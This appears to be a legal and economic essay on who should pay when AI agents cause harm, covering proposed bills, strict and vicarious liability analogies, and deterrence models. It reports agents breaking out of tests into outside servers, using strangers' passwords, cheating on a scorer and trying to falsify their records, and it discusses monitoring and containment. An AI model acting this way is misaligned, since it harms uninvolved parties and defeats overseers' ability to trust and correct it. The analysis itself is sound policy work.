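The bill would let individuals, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General sue developers in federal court. PolicyRisk lists four grounds: careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken express promise, and a product that was dangerous when sold. A jury could infer a defect from some kinds of incident. Deployers could be liable for misusing or modifying a system without permission, though the National Law Review notes that they could ask to be dismissed if the developer is available and solvent. The bill would cover harm that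 happened before it became law if the victim sued afterwards. It would override state law only where the two conflict, according to Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*.

The AI LEAD Act has made little progress. Two more senators signed on in March 2026, but in June WTFVote's *AI LEAD Act* still listed the September 2025 referral to the Senate Judiciary Committee as the bill's latest action. The bill's sponsors were thinking mostly of chatbots and children, and a ground of liability that depends on a sale is hard to apply to an internal prototype.

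Two newer proposals deal with agents directly. Nicholas Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm by their agents. Hawley has announced a bill that would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. He told a Senate hearing that agents are "a product", according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). Calling agents a product fits oddly with a recklessness standard, because the victim of a defective product doesn't normally have to prove even carelessness.

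### Cost and open-source release

Critics usually object that such laws would make AI more expensive and slow its development. At Hawley's hearing, other Republican senators stressed the need to keep up with China. Van Sparrentak answers that nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative, and that people hold its manufacturer liable.

The strength of the cost objection depends on how often agents do harm. In the invented example above, paying for all ten break-ins would cost the developer $5 million a year, or 50 cents a task, which a commercial service could add to its price. Rare disasters are harder to price, and one large judgment could bankrupt a small developer. Under the Directive, a product isn't defective merely because its maker later releases a better one, which gives developers some relief. The European Union also argues that clearer rules will encourage people and businesses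 to adopt AI.

Developers who publish their models for free object that they earn nothing from each copy to pay for insurance, and that they can't update or switch off a copy once somebody has downloaded it. Free models can also help victims, as when Hugging Face used one to read its logs after commercial models refused.

The Directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a company builds such software into a product it sells, the company is liable for any defect, not the volunteers who wrote the software. A company that publishes a free model to attract customers to its paid services may well be acting commercially and so fall outside the exemption. The exemption also assumes that users can freely modify and share the software, which some licences for downloadable models restrict.

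Someone who removes a downloaded model's safeguards may count as its manufacturer under the Directive if the change is substantial and they then supply the model to others or put it into service commercially. That is fair to the original developer, but the new manufacturer a victim has to sue may be a hobbyist with no insurance.

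## Strict and vicarious liability

If an unreleased AI prototype breaks into a company's server, the company may get nothing from the developer, because product liability generally requires a sale and negligence requires carelessness. Some older rules require neither. Under them, courts have often made careful people pay for damage they never intended, caused by water, explosives, animals or employees in their charge. No court appears to have applied these rules to an AI agent that broke into a computer, so the rest of this section relies largely on analogy.

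### Water in a coal mine

In 1860 John Rylands, a mill owner in Lancashire, had contractors build him a reservoir. They found old mine shafts under the site and didn't seal them properly. When the reservoir filled, water burst through the shafts and flooded Thomas Fletcher's coal mine next door. Rylands had not been careless, and people were not generally liable for the carelessness of independent contractors, but the courts still made him pay. Mr Justice Blackburn wrote in 1866 that someone who brings onto his land a thing likely to do mischief if it escapes "must keep it in at his peril". The House of Lords agreed in *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), but confined the rule to "non-natural" uses of land. The judges thought it fair that the man who had created the danger for his own purposes should bear the loss, rather than the neighbour who had no say in it.

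An agent that escapes a test environment seems similar to the escaping water in *Rylands*, and UK Human Rights Blog's *Leaky sandboxes and bursting reservoirs* (2026) compares the two. It also explains that *Rylands* has become a minor branch of private nuisance, the tort that protects people's use of their land. A claimant now needs an interest in the affected land, which a company renting space on a cloud server may not have. Hugging Face also mostly lost staff time rather than the use of its land.

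English law is most likely to matter for Britain's AISI. AISI deliberately connected its agents to the internet, so it is hard to say that they escaped. Australia, home of the Medicare portal, no longer has a separate *Rylands* rule because its High Court absorbed it into negligence in *Burnie Port Authority v General Jones* (1994).

### Abnormally dangerous activities

American courts developed a broader rule, partly from *Rylands* and partly from cases about blasting. Under this rule, no matter how carefully someone dynamites a tree stump, he is liable if a piece of it hits a passer-by.

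The American Law Institute, an organisation of judges, professors and practising lawyers, summarises such case law in its Restatements. These aren't statutes, but courts often follow them. The Second Restatement of Torts (1977) gives six factors for a court to weigh: how likely harm is, how serious it would be, whether reasonable care can remove the risk, how common the activity is, whether it suits the place, and whether its value to the community outweighs the danger. The Third Restatement (2010) replaces these with two conditions, and an activity must meet both:

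1. It creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care.
2. It is not in common usage.

The first condition exists because negligence law already gives people a reason to take care when care can prevent the accident. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a tank car leaked a toxic chemical at a rail yard near Chicago, and the clean-up cost nearly $1 million. A federal appeals court refused to hold the chemical's manufacturer strictly liable for shipping it, because careful maintenance and handling could have prevented the leak.

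The second condition excludes ordinary driving from the rule, although cars kill far more people than dynamite does. Drivers expose one another to roughly the same risk and share the benefits, whereas most of a blaster's neighbours don't do any blasting themselves. In the title of a 2018 article, Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, called this limit a mistake.

The analogy to an AI agent fails most clearly on the kind of harm caused. Under the Third Restatement, strict liability covers physical harm, meaning injury to people or damage to property. Flying rubble causes physical harm, but an agent that copies a database usually doesn't.

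### A hacking test and an office assistant

Two hypothetical agents run on the same model. One is taking a developer's hacking test with its filters off. The other is sold to the public with its filters on, and it sorts an accountant's email and books her travel.

The hacking test easily meets the condition about common usage, since only a few AI companies, testing firms and government institutes run such tests on the most capable models. The condition about reasonable care is harder to meet. Anthropic could have removed nearly all the risk by disconnecting its machines, so its test looks like the leaking tank car. OpenAI's test is a better candidate for strict liability, because its agents got out even though OpenAI had tried to contain them. AISI's test is perhaps an even better candidate, because it needed the live internet, although live monitoring might have made it much safer.

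A developer can defend against a negligence claim by arguing that no reasonable precaution could have stopped its agents. But the more convincing that argument is, the stronger the case that the test was abnormally dangerous.

The victim would still have to show a "highly significant" risk of *physical* harm. Intrusions were rare in Anthropic's runs, and nobody was hurt in any of the 2026 cases. A small chance of severe harm can be enough, and an agent that shut down a hospital's network might cause such harm, but nobody yet has good evidence of how likely that is.

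The office assistant almost certainly fails. Anyone can buy one, so it is heading for common usage if it isn't there already, and under the Third Restatement that settles the matter however dangerous it is. Under the Second, common usage only counts against strict liability, and a court would weigh it with the rest:

| Factor in the Second Restatement | Hacking test without filters | Office assistant |
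|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of harm | Arguably high, since the agent's task is to break into things | Low for each task, though people give it a great many |
| Seriousness of harm | Possibly great, if it reaches a hospital or power company | Usually small, such as a wrong booking or a deleted file |
| Whether care can remove the risk | Disputed, especially if the test needs the internet | Largely, by limiting what it can reach and asking before risky steps |
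| Common usage | No | Yes, or soon |
| Suitability of the place | Hardly relevant, because the harm travels over a network | Hardly relevant |
| Value to the community | High, because tests reveal dangers before release | High |

So the drug company could receive compensation or nothing for the same intrusion, depending on what the agent was doing at the time. Hacking tests may also become common. Ramakrishnan expects more developers to build models with highly dangerous abilities, which will make it harder to call the work abnormal. He adds that courts have generally refused to impose strict liability for *selling* dangerous things, such as guns, as opposed to using them. That refusal helps the developer of the office assistant but not a developer running its own test.

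### Tigers, dogs and horses

Anyone who keeps a tiger is liable for the injuries it causes, no matter how good the cage is. The species is dangerous and few people need to keep one, so the keeper bears the risk, even if the particular animal is tame. In *Behrens v Bertram Mills Circus* (1957), a small dog frightened a trained elephant, which knocked down a booth and injured a performer inside. The judge accepted that this elephant was no more dangerous than a cow, but held the circus liable just as he would have for a wild elephant.

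Under the traditional rule, the keeper of a dog, horse or other domestic animal is strictly liable only if he knows, or has reason to know, that the particular animal is unusually dangerous. A dog's first bite often gives him that knowledge. If one copy of an AI model breaks into a server, that could count as notice to its developer that every copy is dangerous.

Britain's Animals Act 1971 goes further, covering dangerous behaviour that is normal for a species only in particular circumstances. In *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2003), something terrified three horses, and they broke out of their field onto a main road, where one hit a car. Horses don't usually behave like that unless they panic, and the owners knew it. The House of Lords held the owners liable by three votes to two, though nobody had proved them careless. OpenAI's agents were a little like those horses, because a developer now knows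 what agents may do when they can't finish a task honestly.

A court couldn't simply classify a model as it would a tiger or a dog, because the same model can be docile in an office product and dangerous in a test with the filters off. An animal also usually has one obvious keeper, while an agent may run on its developer's servers and take instructions from a university group. But a developer shapes its model's tendencies and gives it tools, while a zoo doesn't train its tigers to be dangerous. This is a reason to treat the developer more strictly than the zoo.

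### Detours and frolics

An employer is liable for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work. The employer chooses and directs them, profits from what they do, and usually has more money. The Third Restatement of Agency, as Ramakrishnan quotes it, excludes from this liability an "independent course of conduct" that the employee doesn't intend to serve any purpose of the employer. Criminal law has its own version of vicarious liability, which varies more between countries.

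The traditional term for such conduct is "frolic". In *Joel v Morison* (1834), an English judge explained that a master is liable for a driver who makes a detour while on the master's business, but not for one who is "on a frolic of his own". *Acting with AI* (2026) applies this distinction to cases of "autonomous drift", where the user did not choose the harmful path and the developer did not specifically foresee it.

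The university group's agent was on a detour because it logged in to the drug company's server to get data for the group's summary. The Medicare agent was probably on a detour too. The Hugging Face attack looks more like a frolic, because cheating on OpenAI's test did not benefit OpenAI.

Courts have ruled both ways on whether an employer should pay for harm caused by a human employee who wasn't acting in its interests. An auditor at the British supermarket chain Morrisons, who had a grudge against the company, published the payroll details of nearly 100,000 colleagues. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court held that Morrisons was not vicariously liable. In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), a drunken sailor returning to his ship turned some valves and flooded the dry dock it was in. An American appeals court made the government pay because such damage was a characteristic risk of its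 activities, even though the sailor was serving no purpose of the government's. By the same reasoning, hacking by an AI agent is surely a characteristic risk of testing its ability to hack.

Employer liability therefore suits the office assistant better than the test, and roughly the reverse is true of the rule on abnormally dangerous activities. Employer liability has limits even for the office assistant. Ramakrishnan points out that once someone downloads a free model and runs it at home, the model no longer acts on its developer's behalf in any ordinary sense.

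### An employee who can't commit a wrong

An employer is normally vicariously liable because its employee has committed a tort by breaching a duty owed to others. An AI agent has no legal duties, so it may have committed no tort for which anyone else could be liable.

One solution is to treat the agent's act as the company's own. In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for false statements in its AI search summaries. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the court's description of the summaries as "above all an expression of Google's business activities". Nobody had to show that the AI had done wrong. This works well for false statements, but many wrongs also require intent, and Google's ownership of a summary doesn't establish intent.

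*We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* proposes to fill that gap with the agent's own intent. Any company that deploys a model would be liable for the model's actions as if the company had taken them itself, and where intent matters, a court would examine the model's intent. OpenAI would be liable as if it had hacked Hugging Face itself. The proposal is easier to defend as a rule about compensation than as a rule of criminal law, where it would be harsh for the same reasons that count against attributing each agent's intent to its company.

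Another solution is to imagine that a human had done the same thing. Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 8052* (2026), a bill that four state representatives introduced in February, would make a developer liable, whatever care it had taken, if:

- its AI system caused the injury
- the system's conduct would have been negligence, an intentional tort or a crime in "an adult human of sound mind"
- neither the user nor anyone who had modified the system intended that conduct or brought it about by negligence

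A developer could not defend itself by arguing that AI has no mental states. If a person who acted as the system did, in similar circumstances, would have had the necessary state of mind, the court would presume that the system had it too, unless the developer proved otherwise. For Claude Mythos 5's malicious package, the presumption would depend on whether a human in the model's place would have believed that the internet was fake. Anthropic thinks a human probably would not have believed this, so the presumption would apply.

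In an internal test, the developer is also the user, so on a literal reading of the bill, OpenAI could escape strict liability in the Hugging Face case by pointing to its own carelessness. Hugging Face would then have to sue for negligence and would again face the economic loss rule. The bill also doesn't define "injuries", so it is unclear whether the cost of rebuilding a server counts as one.

In return, developers would get a complete defence, even to negligence claims, if they showed that the system met the standard of care for humans doing the same job. An earlier version, Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 5224* (2025), made the same showing a defence only to strict liability. Under the newer text, a developer that ignored a cheap fix would owe nothing as long as its agent behaved no worse than a competent human.

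Ramakrishnan has little difficulty with the idea that an agent can do what would be an intentional tort, but artificial negligence troubles him more. If nearly every doctor uses the same model to diagnose a disease, comparing its error rate with theirs means comparing the model with itself. He also imagines a model that carefully consults a database and passes on its false claim that a mushroom is edible. The model may have acted reasonably, but that shouldn't excuse a developer who carelessly supplied the database. These are good objections to relying on the human comparison alone, but they matter less for break-ins, because most people can say whether a research assistant who found a stranger's password should have used it.

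### Weil's case for strict liability

The law professor Gabriel Weil has made the best-known case for holding developers of advanced AI strictly liable. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares them to people who blast with dynamite or keep a pet tiger. His economic premise, set out in a reply to Ramakrishnan and two co-authors, is that developers impose risks on outsiders without bearing the cost.

Weil thinks courts could do much of this without new legislation by treating the training and deployment of unpredictable and uncontrollable systems as an abnormally dangerous activity. He accepts that this would significantly extend the present rule. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he suggests that state legislatures could also tell their courts to apply strict liability. He supported Rhode Island's 2025 bill, which the state's General Assembly described as protecting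 people who weren't users of the system.

Some harms would be too large for any company to pay for. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposes addressing these with punitive damages, which a court adds to ordinary compensation. A developer would then pay for having risked a catastrophe even if only a smaller accident happened. Weil suggests that some of the punitive damages could go into an AI safety fund. He would also require more liability insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities.

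Renee Henson reaches a similar conclusion in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, relying on AI developers' own admissions that they don't know what their technology can do. So does Porcaro in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, which presents strict liability as a modest step for a world where models do routine corporate work and occasionally hack infrastructure.

Weil's main objection to negligence, in a 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan discusses, is that it depends on finding a precaution the defendant failed to take. If current science can't predict or prevent an agent's behaviour, there is no such precaution. Ramakrishnan answers that a court can find that releasing a dangerous system was itself negligent. He quotes a judge in *Bolton v Stone* (1951), in which a cricket ball hit a woman outside the ground. The judge thought that if cricket couldn't be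 played there without substantial risk, it shouldn't be played there at all.

That is a fair answer when the risk was unreasonable, but it doesn't help the victim of a worthwhile, carefully run test. The disagreement is over who should bear that victim's loss. Weil would make the developer pay, as a cost of running the test, while Ramakrishnan would sometimes leave the loss with the victim because the public benefits from the activity.

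### Whether developers would do less good

Ramakrishnan's main objection is that strict liability makes a developer pay for all the harm its model does, although the developer collects only part of the benefit. For example, if a developer has to pay whenever someone misuses its model's answer about safe doses of a common medicine, it has a reason to make the model refuse far too often. Under negligence, the developer would pay only if giving the answer was unjustified.

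An old reply appears in *Powell v Fall* (1880), in which sparks from a traction engine set fire to a haystack. The judge thought the machine ought not to be running if it didn't earn enough to cover the damage it did. Weil replies that the government should subsidise AI work that benefits the public. Ramakrishnan doubts this would help, because a general subsidy wouldn't stop the developer from restricting the particular answers that expose it to lawsuits.

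His argument is strong for medical advice but much weaker for break-ins, because the public loses little when an agent becomes more reluctant to use strangers' passwords. Hacking tests are the difficult case, because outsiders benefit when a developer discovers what its model can do. A legislature could support such testing directly by helping to insure tests that meet agreed safety standards.

Testifying against H 8052 for the industry group TechNet, Gilrein (2026) argued that strict liability would remove the incentive to invest in safety. That seems mostly wrong, because a developer that pays for every accident saves money whenever it prevents one. It does lose the chance to use its precautions as a defence. Gilrein's point about open-source software was stronger. The bill counts anyone who fine-tunes an existing model as a developer, so a volunteer who adjusted a free model could face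 the same liability as OpenAI.

### Victims with weak security

A developer might reasonably object to paying for break-ins that succeeded because of a weak password, as some of those involving Anthropic did. It can't inspect every server, and what it owed would depend on how well strangers had secured their systems.

The Third Restatement partly supports this objection. Its test concerns the danger that remains when *everyone* takes reasonable care, presumably including server owners. If decent passwords would have kept most agents out, a court has less reason to call the activity abnormally dangerous.

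Under strict liability, the Third Restatement still allows a court to reduce a careless victim's damages according to the victim's share of responsibility, as in a negligence case. Companies would probably keep protecting their systems even if AI developers had to pay for accidents, because criminals would still attack those systems and seldom pay for the damage. Although a developer can't fix a stranger's weak password, it can train and restrict its agent not to try it.

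### Developer or deployer

Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that the White House prefers lawsuits to new safety rules, but that experts doubt whether American law covers rogue agents. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, expects conflict over who pays. The bill that Senator Josh Hawley announced now has a Democratic co-sponsor, Chris Murphy. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, reports that it would expose both the developers and the operators of agents to civil and criminal liability for hacking.

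When both are named, a sensible way to divide the cost is to charge whoever controlled the decision that led to the harm, since that party could have decided differently. Anat Lior told Axios that the leading AI companies are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, but that companies hosting or deploying models may deserve a share when their choices contribute to the harm.

| Decision | Who usually controls it | Example |
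|---|---|---|
| How the model behaves at a boundary | Developer | OpenAI's training had rewarded cheating |
| Whether filters and monitoring are on | Developer for a public product; whoever runs a test | AISI switched off the filters on other companies' models |
| Which passwords, files and sites the agent may use | Deployer, within the product's settings | The university group let its agent use any password it found |
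| Whether to stop the agent | Whoever is running it | AISI contained its agents within about an hour of the alert |

Under this approach, AISI would bear most of the cost of its own runs, and the university group would share the cost of its agent's break-in with the developer. H 8052 is cruder because the developer escapes strict liability altogether if the user's negligence led to the agent's conduct. This would give developers a strong reason to blame their customers. After a long argument about the university group's settings, the drug company might then have to sue the group, which has little money.

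*We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* proposes making the deployer fully responsible, which would avoid that argument. This is simple for the victim, and a large deployer could negotiate for the developer to cover its losses. A small business that buys an agent on standard terms probably couldn't, and it has no control over how the developer trained the model.

Britain separates compensation from blame for self-driving cars. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. A similar scheme for AI agents would let the drug company collect before the developer and the university group had settled which of them was responsible. It would need compulsory insurance, as Weil proposes, and some way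 to compensate the victims of people who download a free model and never buy insurance. Britain has a fund for the victims of uninsured drivers, which other motorists pay for through their premiums.

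## Whom a penalty can deter

Making somebody pay for a break-in compensates the victim, and it may also prevent the next one. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, treats crime as an ordinary choice. A person commits an offence if he expects to gain more from it than from spending his time and resources on something else. Leaving aside attitudes to risk, a penalty deters him when

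p × S > G

where p is the chance of punishment, S is the size of the punishment and G is what he gains. If a thief can sell a drug company's trial results for $50,000, a one in ten chance of losing $400,000 won't stop him, because it costs him $40,000 on average. A one in ten chance of losing $600,000 should.

Nobody at OpenAI weighed the gain from breaking into Hugging Face against the penalty, and no person chose to break in. Becker's formula describes such a choice, so it fails here. By the formula, even a tiny penalty should have prevented the break-in, because the company gained nothing from it.

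### The choices that came earlier

People at OpenAI did make other choices that led to the attack, and each had some advantage for the company. The examples below come from OpenAI's technical report, but the advantages are partly inferred.

| Choice | What OpenAI did | Likely advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Left some broken tasks and exploitable graders in its training runs | Less checking of a huge number of tasks |
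| Safeguards | Concentrated its monitoring of models' written reasoning on internal coding, not research | Lower cost, fewer interruptions |
| Access | Gave many research agents the same login to a package server | A simpler setup |
| Scale | Let some agents reason for far longer than its products allow | A better estimate of what the models could do |

A penalty can influence all of these. For example, OpenAI says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. A company that expects to be penalized for break-ins has a reason to buy such monitoring beforehand, if the monitoring costs less than the penalties.

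The company still has to pass that reason on to its staff. The on-call responders who let a test continue on 27 June would not have paid a fine themselves. A fine affects what people like them do only if managers respond by changing the rules for stopping a test, or by making clear that nobody will suffer for stopping one unnecessarily.

### How carefully, and how much

In *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, Shavell (2002) separates how carefully people do something from how much of it they do. The next two tables apply his numbers to a developer that runs rounds of hacking tests, with each of his units worth $100,000. An intrusion costs outsiders $10 million.

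| Care taken in each round | Cost of care | Chance of an intrusion | Expected harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 15% | $1.5 million | $1.5 million |
| Check the connections | $0.3 million | 10% | $1.0 million | $1.3 million |
| Check them and watch the run live | $0.6 million | 8% | $0.8 million | $1.4 million |

Checking the connections is the best policy for society. Watching the run as well would cost another $300,000 and prevent only $200,000 of expected harm.

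Both negligence and strict liability lead the developer to that policy. Under strict liability, the developer pays the whole total in the last column, so it picks the policy with the lowest total. Under negligence, if the courts require a check, the developer can spend $300,000 on it and owe nothing, or skip it and expect to pay $1.5 million.

The rules differ over how many rounds the developer will run. Each further round is worth less to it than the one before:

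| Rounds | Value to the developer | Value minus care | Value minus care and expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4.0 million | $3.7 million | $2.7 million |
| 2 | $6.0 million | $5.4 million | **$3.4 million** |
| 3 | $6.9 million | **$6.0 million** | $3.0 million |
| 4 | $7.1 million | $5.9 million | $1.9 million |

A careful developer owes nothing under negligence, so it decides by the third column and runs three rounds. Under strict liability it decides by the last column and runs two. The third round is worth $900,000 to the developer, but it costs $300,000 in care and causes $1 million of expected harm. With no liability, the developer would take no care and run four rounds.

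In symbols, let z be the number of rounds, b(z) their value, x the spending on care in each round, q(x) the chance of an intrusion and h the harm. The developer maximises

- b(z) − z[x + q(x)h] under strict liability
- b(z) − zx under negligence, once it takes the care that courts require

The difference is zq(x)h, the harm that remains despite reasonable care. It matters most for activities that stay dangerous however carefully people do them, and the law uses roughly the same test for strict liability.

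Courts could ask whether a careful developer ran too many tests. Shavell explains that they seldom do this because they would need to know how much people benefit from an activity and how often they do it. His example is a court trying to find out how many times someone had walked a dog before it bit anyone. Counting is easier with AI agents because developers generally log their runs, but a judge would still struggle to say what the hundred-thousandth run was worth.

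Strict liability also gives people a reason to take precautions that a court can't see. Shavell's example is how often a driver looks in the mirror. For an AI developer, an example might be how thoroughly staff removed training tasks that rewarded cheating. A victim would find that very hard to prove, so the incentive to take unseen precautions is perhaps the best economic argument for strict liability for AI agents.

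Ramakrishnan's objection to strict liability is based on the public benefit of testing, which the model leaves out. If the third round also revealed a danger, and knowing about it was worth $500,000 to the public, the round would be worth $1.4 million and cost $1.3 million, but the developer still wouldn't run it.

Strict liability can also work badly when two companies share responsibility. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, shows that if they act independently and split the damages, each has too little reason to be careful. Suppose Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, would each pay half of a $10 million loss. A safety check that costs $300,000 and reduces the chance of that loss from 15% to 10% would cut expected losses by $500,000 overall, but by only $250,000 for the company that pays for it, so neither company runs the check. Under negligence, a company would face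 the whole loss if it alone had been careless. The two companies could also solve the problem by agreeing in advance who checks the connections and sharing the cost.

A negligence rule can make companies too cautious when they don't know what standard a court will apply. A company can be liable for the whole loss if it falls just short of the standard, so it may pay for extra precautions. AI testing has no settled standard yet, so some developers may be too cautious for this reason.

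### Damages for harm that usually goes undetected

These calculations assume that the victim knows whom to sue. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach about its models' intrusions had noticed anything.

Suppose an intrusion does $2 million of harm, and victims trace such intrusions to the developer one time in four. If the developer pays $2 million each time a victim finds it, an intrusion costs it $500,000 on average. It would then refuse to spend $1 million to prevent an intrusion that was certain to happen, even though that would save its victim $2 million. To correct this, the court has to divide the harm, H, by the chance of liability, p:

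H ÷ p = $2 million ÷ 0.25 = $8 million

The developer then expects to pay $2 million per intrusion, the same as the harm.

American courts can award punitive damages on top of compensation for the harm. Polinsky and Shavell (1998) argue in *Punitive Damages* that, for deterrence, courts should ordinarily award them if, and only if, the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. Calandrillo (2012) adds that it shouldn't matter whether the defendant escaped earlier claims by design or by luck, and finds no economic justification for requiring intentional or morally reprehensible conduct before awarding punitive damages.

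The law usually requires something of that kind. In California, a plaintiff seeking punitive damages needs clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. Malice can include despicable conduct in conscious disregard of other people's rights, so a developer that ignored repeated warnings might qualify. A merely careless developer would pay only $2 million, even if three similar intrusions had gone undetected.

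The US Constitution also limits the multiplier. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation would rarely be acceptable. An $8 million award made up of $2 million in compensation and $6 million in punitive damages has a ratio of three to one, which is below that level. If victims found the developer only one time in 20, the formula would require a $40 million award, and the ratio would be 19 to one.

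Nobody knows p for AI agents, because nobody knows how many intrusions victims never trace. An auditor could estimate p by examining a random sample of developers' logs. If the sample contained 20 intrusions and victims had traced five on their own, p would be about one in four. It would also vary between cases. Hugging Face noticed its intruders and went to the police within days, so there is much less reason to multiply its damages than those of a victim that noticed nothing.

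Governments can raise p instead of S, for example by requiring better logs and regular audits. Becker reports that people with judicial experience commonly believe the chance of punishment affects crime more than its severity does. But catching more offenders costs money, while a larger fine costs the state almost nothing if the offender can pay it.

### Companies that can't pay

A company can't lose more than it owns, so a fine deters too little if the offender's wealth is less than the harm, as Polinsky and Shavell (2005) note in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*. Large developers could easily have paid for the harm from the 2026 intrusions, but one lawsuit might bankrupt a start-up that runs its own agents.

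In the example of the hacking tests, checking the connections costs $300,000 and lowers the chance of a $10 million loss from 15% to 10%. Suppose a start-up has only $3 million. Under strict liability, the check saves it 5% of $3 million, or $150,000, which is less than the check costs, so it skips the check. Under negligence, the check removes its liability and saves it 15% of $3 million, or $450,000, so it makes the check. On these numbers, a company has a reason to make the check under strict liability only if it has at least $6 million, but under negligence it needs only $2 million. (This ignores that a victim can't collect the money spent on the check.) Strict liability therefore works best against developers with plenty of money, and multiplying damages doesn't further deter a company that already can't pay.

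Shavell's economic argument for vicarious liability applies rather well to AI agents. He favours making a second party pay when the one who does the damage has too little money or information, and the second party can influence the risk. An AI agent is the extreme case of having too little money, since it owns nothing. Its developer can influence the risk by retraining it or taking away its internet connection, much as an employer can train a driver or buy a safer lorry.

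Compulsory insurance is another solution. If insurers can see what precautions a company takes, they can charge careful companies less, which gives companies an incentive to be careful when the threat of a lawsuit can't. But if insurers can't see them, compulsory insurance can make matters worse, because a company with full cover has little reason to be careful. Shavell considers banning liability insurance in such cases. An insurer of AI agents would therefore need access to logs and test results, and the right to inspect a developer's safeguards.

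Some insurers have been trying to avoid the risk instead. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related liabilities. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions at that time. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for much of the American industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI from January 2026. The broadest exclusion removes general liability cover for injury, property damage, and wrongs such as defamation. Unlike a war exclusion, it applies regardless of who was responsible for the harm.

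The exclusions may have little immediate effect on a victim like the drug company, because general liability policies normally don't treat electronic data as tangible property and might not have paid for a copied database anyway. Cyber and professional liability policies matter more. A broad AI exclusion in one of those could leave the drug company with a judgment against a university group that can't pay it. The exclusions also make compulsory insurance harder to introduce, since a government can't sensibly require companies to buy coverage that insurers won't sell.

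In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering specialist insurance through Lloyd's of London against losses from AI systems that perform worse than expected. Armilla assesses a system before insuring it, which is the sort of inspection that Shavell's argument requires. But the "worse than expected" test fits poorly when an agent causes harm while completing its task well, for example by breaking into somebody's server to do it.

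A government could also tax the risk itself. Shavell gives the example of a firm with $100,000 that has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. The firm could not pay for the accident, but it could pay a $10,000 tax on the expected harm. A similar tax on each round of hacking tests would discourage a developer from running too many, if a regulator could estimate the risk reasonably well.

### Rewarding those who report

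Heavy penalties can make detection harder. Much of what victims know about the 2026 intrusions came from the developers, and a company that expects to pay $8 million if it admits to an intrusion has a strong reason to keep quiet.

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, show how a law can encourage reporting without weakening deterrence. It offers a smaller penalty, R, to anyone who reports. An offender will accept if

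R ≤ p × S

In the example, a developer that stays silent has a one-in-four chance of paying $8 million, so it pays $2 million on average. If the penalty after reporting is slightly less than $2 million, the developer is better off reporting. An intrusion still costs it about $2 million, so it has hardly any more reason to be careless. The authorities save the cost of searching for the developer, and the developer pays a predictable amount instead of risking a much larger one. Kaplow and Shavell find that the argument applies equally well to accidents.

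The reduced penalty equals the harm, so a court could order ordinary compensation from developers that report and multiplied damages from those that don't.

In practice, R includes everything that follows from reporting, such as bad publicity, investigations and lawsuits that quote the company's own account. OpenAI has faced a state subpoena and two lawsuits since it disclosed the Hugging Face attack. When detection is unlikely, even having to pay ordinary compensation can discourage reporting. If victims trace intrusions one time in 20 and the penalty for silence stays at $8 million, silence costs $400,000 on average. If reporting meant paying the victim $2 million, a developer would do better to say nothing, unless the law raised the penalty for silence to $40 million.

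Kaplow and Shavell also assume that people know what they have done. OpenAI and Anthropic both had to search old records to find some of their incidents. If reporting costs the same on average as silence, a developer has no reason to pay for a search. The law would have to make the discount for reporting large enough to cover the search, or penalise developers who fail to search.

Anthropic did search and report, although its victims hadn't noticed anything. It may have been more concerned about its reputation than about the legal consequences, or its staff may have thought it was the right thing to do. A less well-known company might behave differently.

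Other industries have tried several ways to encourage reporting:

| Scheme | Treatment of those who report | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation Safety Reporting System, run by NASA | The US aviation regulator generally doesn't fine pilots or suspend their licences | The breach must be inadvertent, and the pilot must report within ten days. Accidents and crimes don't qualify |
| US Environmental Protection Agency's audit policy | The agency waives 75% or all of the part of the fine that reflects the seriousness of the breach | The company must generally report within 21 days and fix the problem. Repeat breaches and serious harm don't qualify |
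| US law on releases of hazardous substances | No discount, but failing to report is a separate offence | Applies to releases above set quantities |
| Australia's proposal for AI developers | Some legal protection | The government hasn't decided the details |

The aviation system seems to be the best model for early warnings about AI agents. It protects people who made an honest mistake, and because it excludes accidents, it mostly collects reports of near misses. In May, before the Medicare intrusion, OpenAI's staff saw an agent using the internet without permission. A similar scheme could have protected a report of that incident without affecting any later victim's right to compensation.

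### Threatening the agent

Unlike the people and companies discussed so far, an AI agent has no money to lose, so a fine will not deter it unless its training has given it a reason to care about being fined. This limits how far Becker's theory applies to AI agents, even though they pursue goals and can compare the likely results of their actions.

Although the agents in the Hugging Face attack expected the scorer to disqualify them for cheating, many cheated anyway, and some tried to falsify their records. In Becker's terms, they tried to reduce p, the probability of being caught and punished. This shows that a threat can lead to concealment instead of obedience. A human fraudster might do the same, so it isn't evidence that threats can't affect agents.

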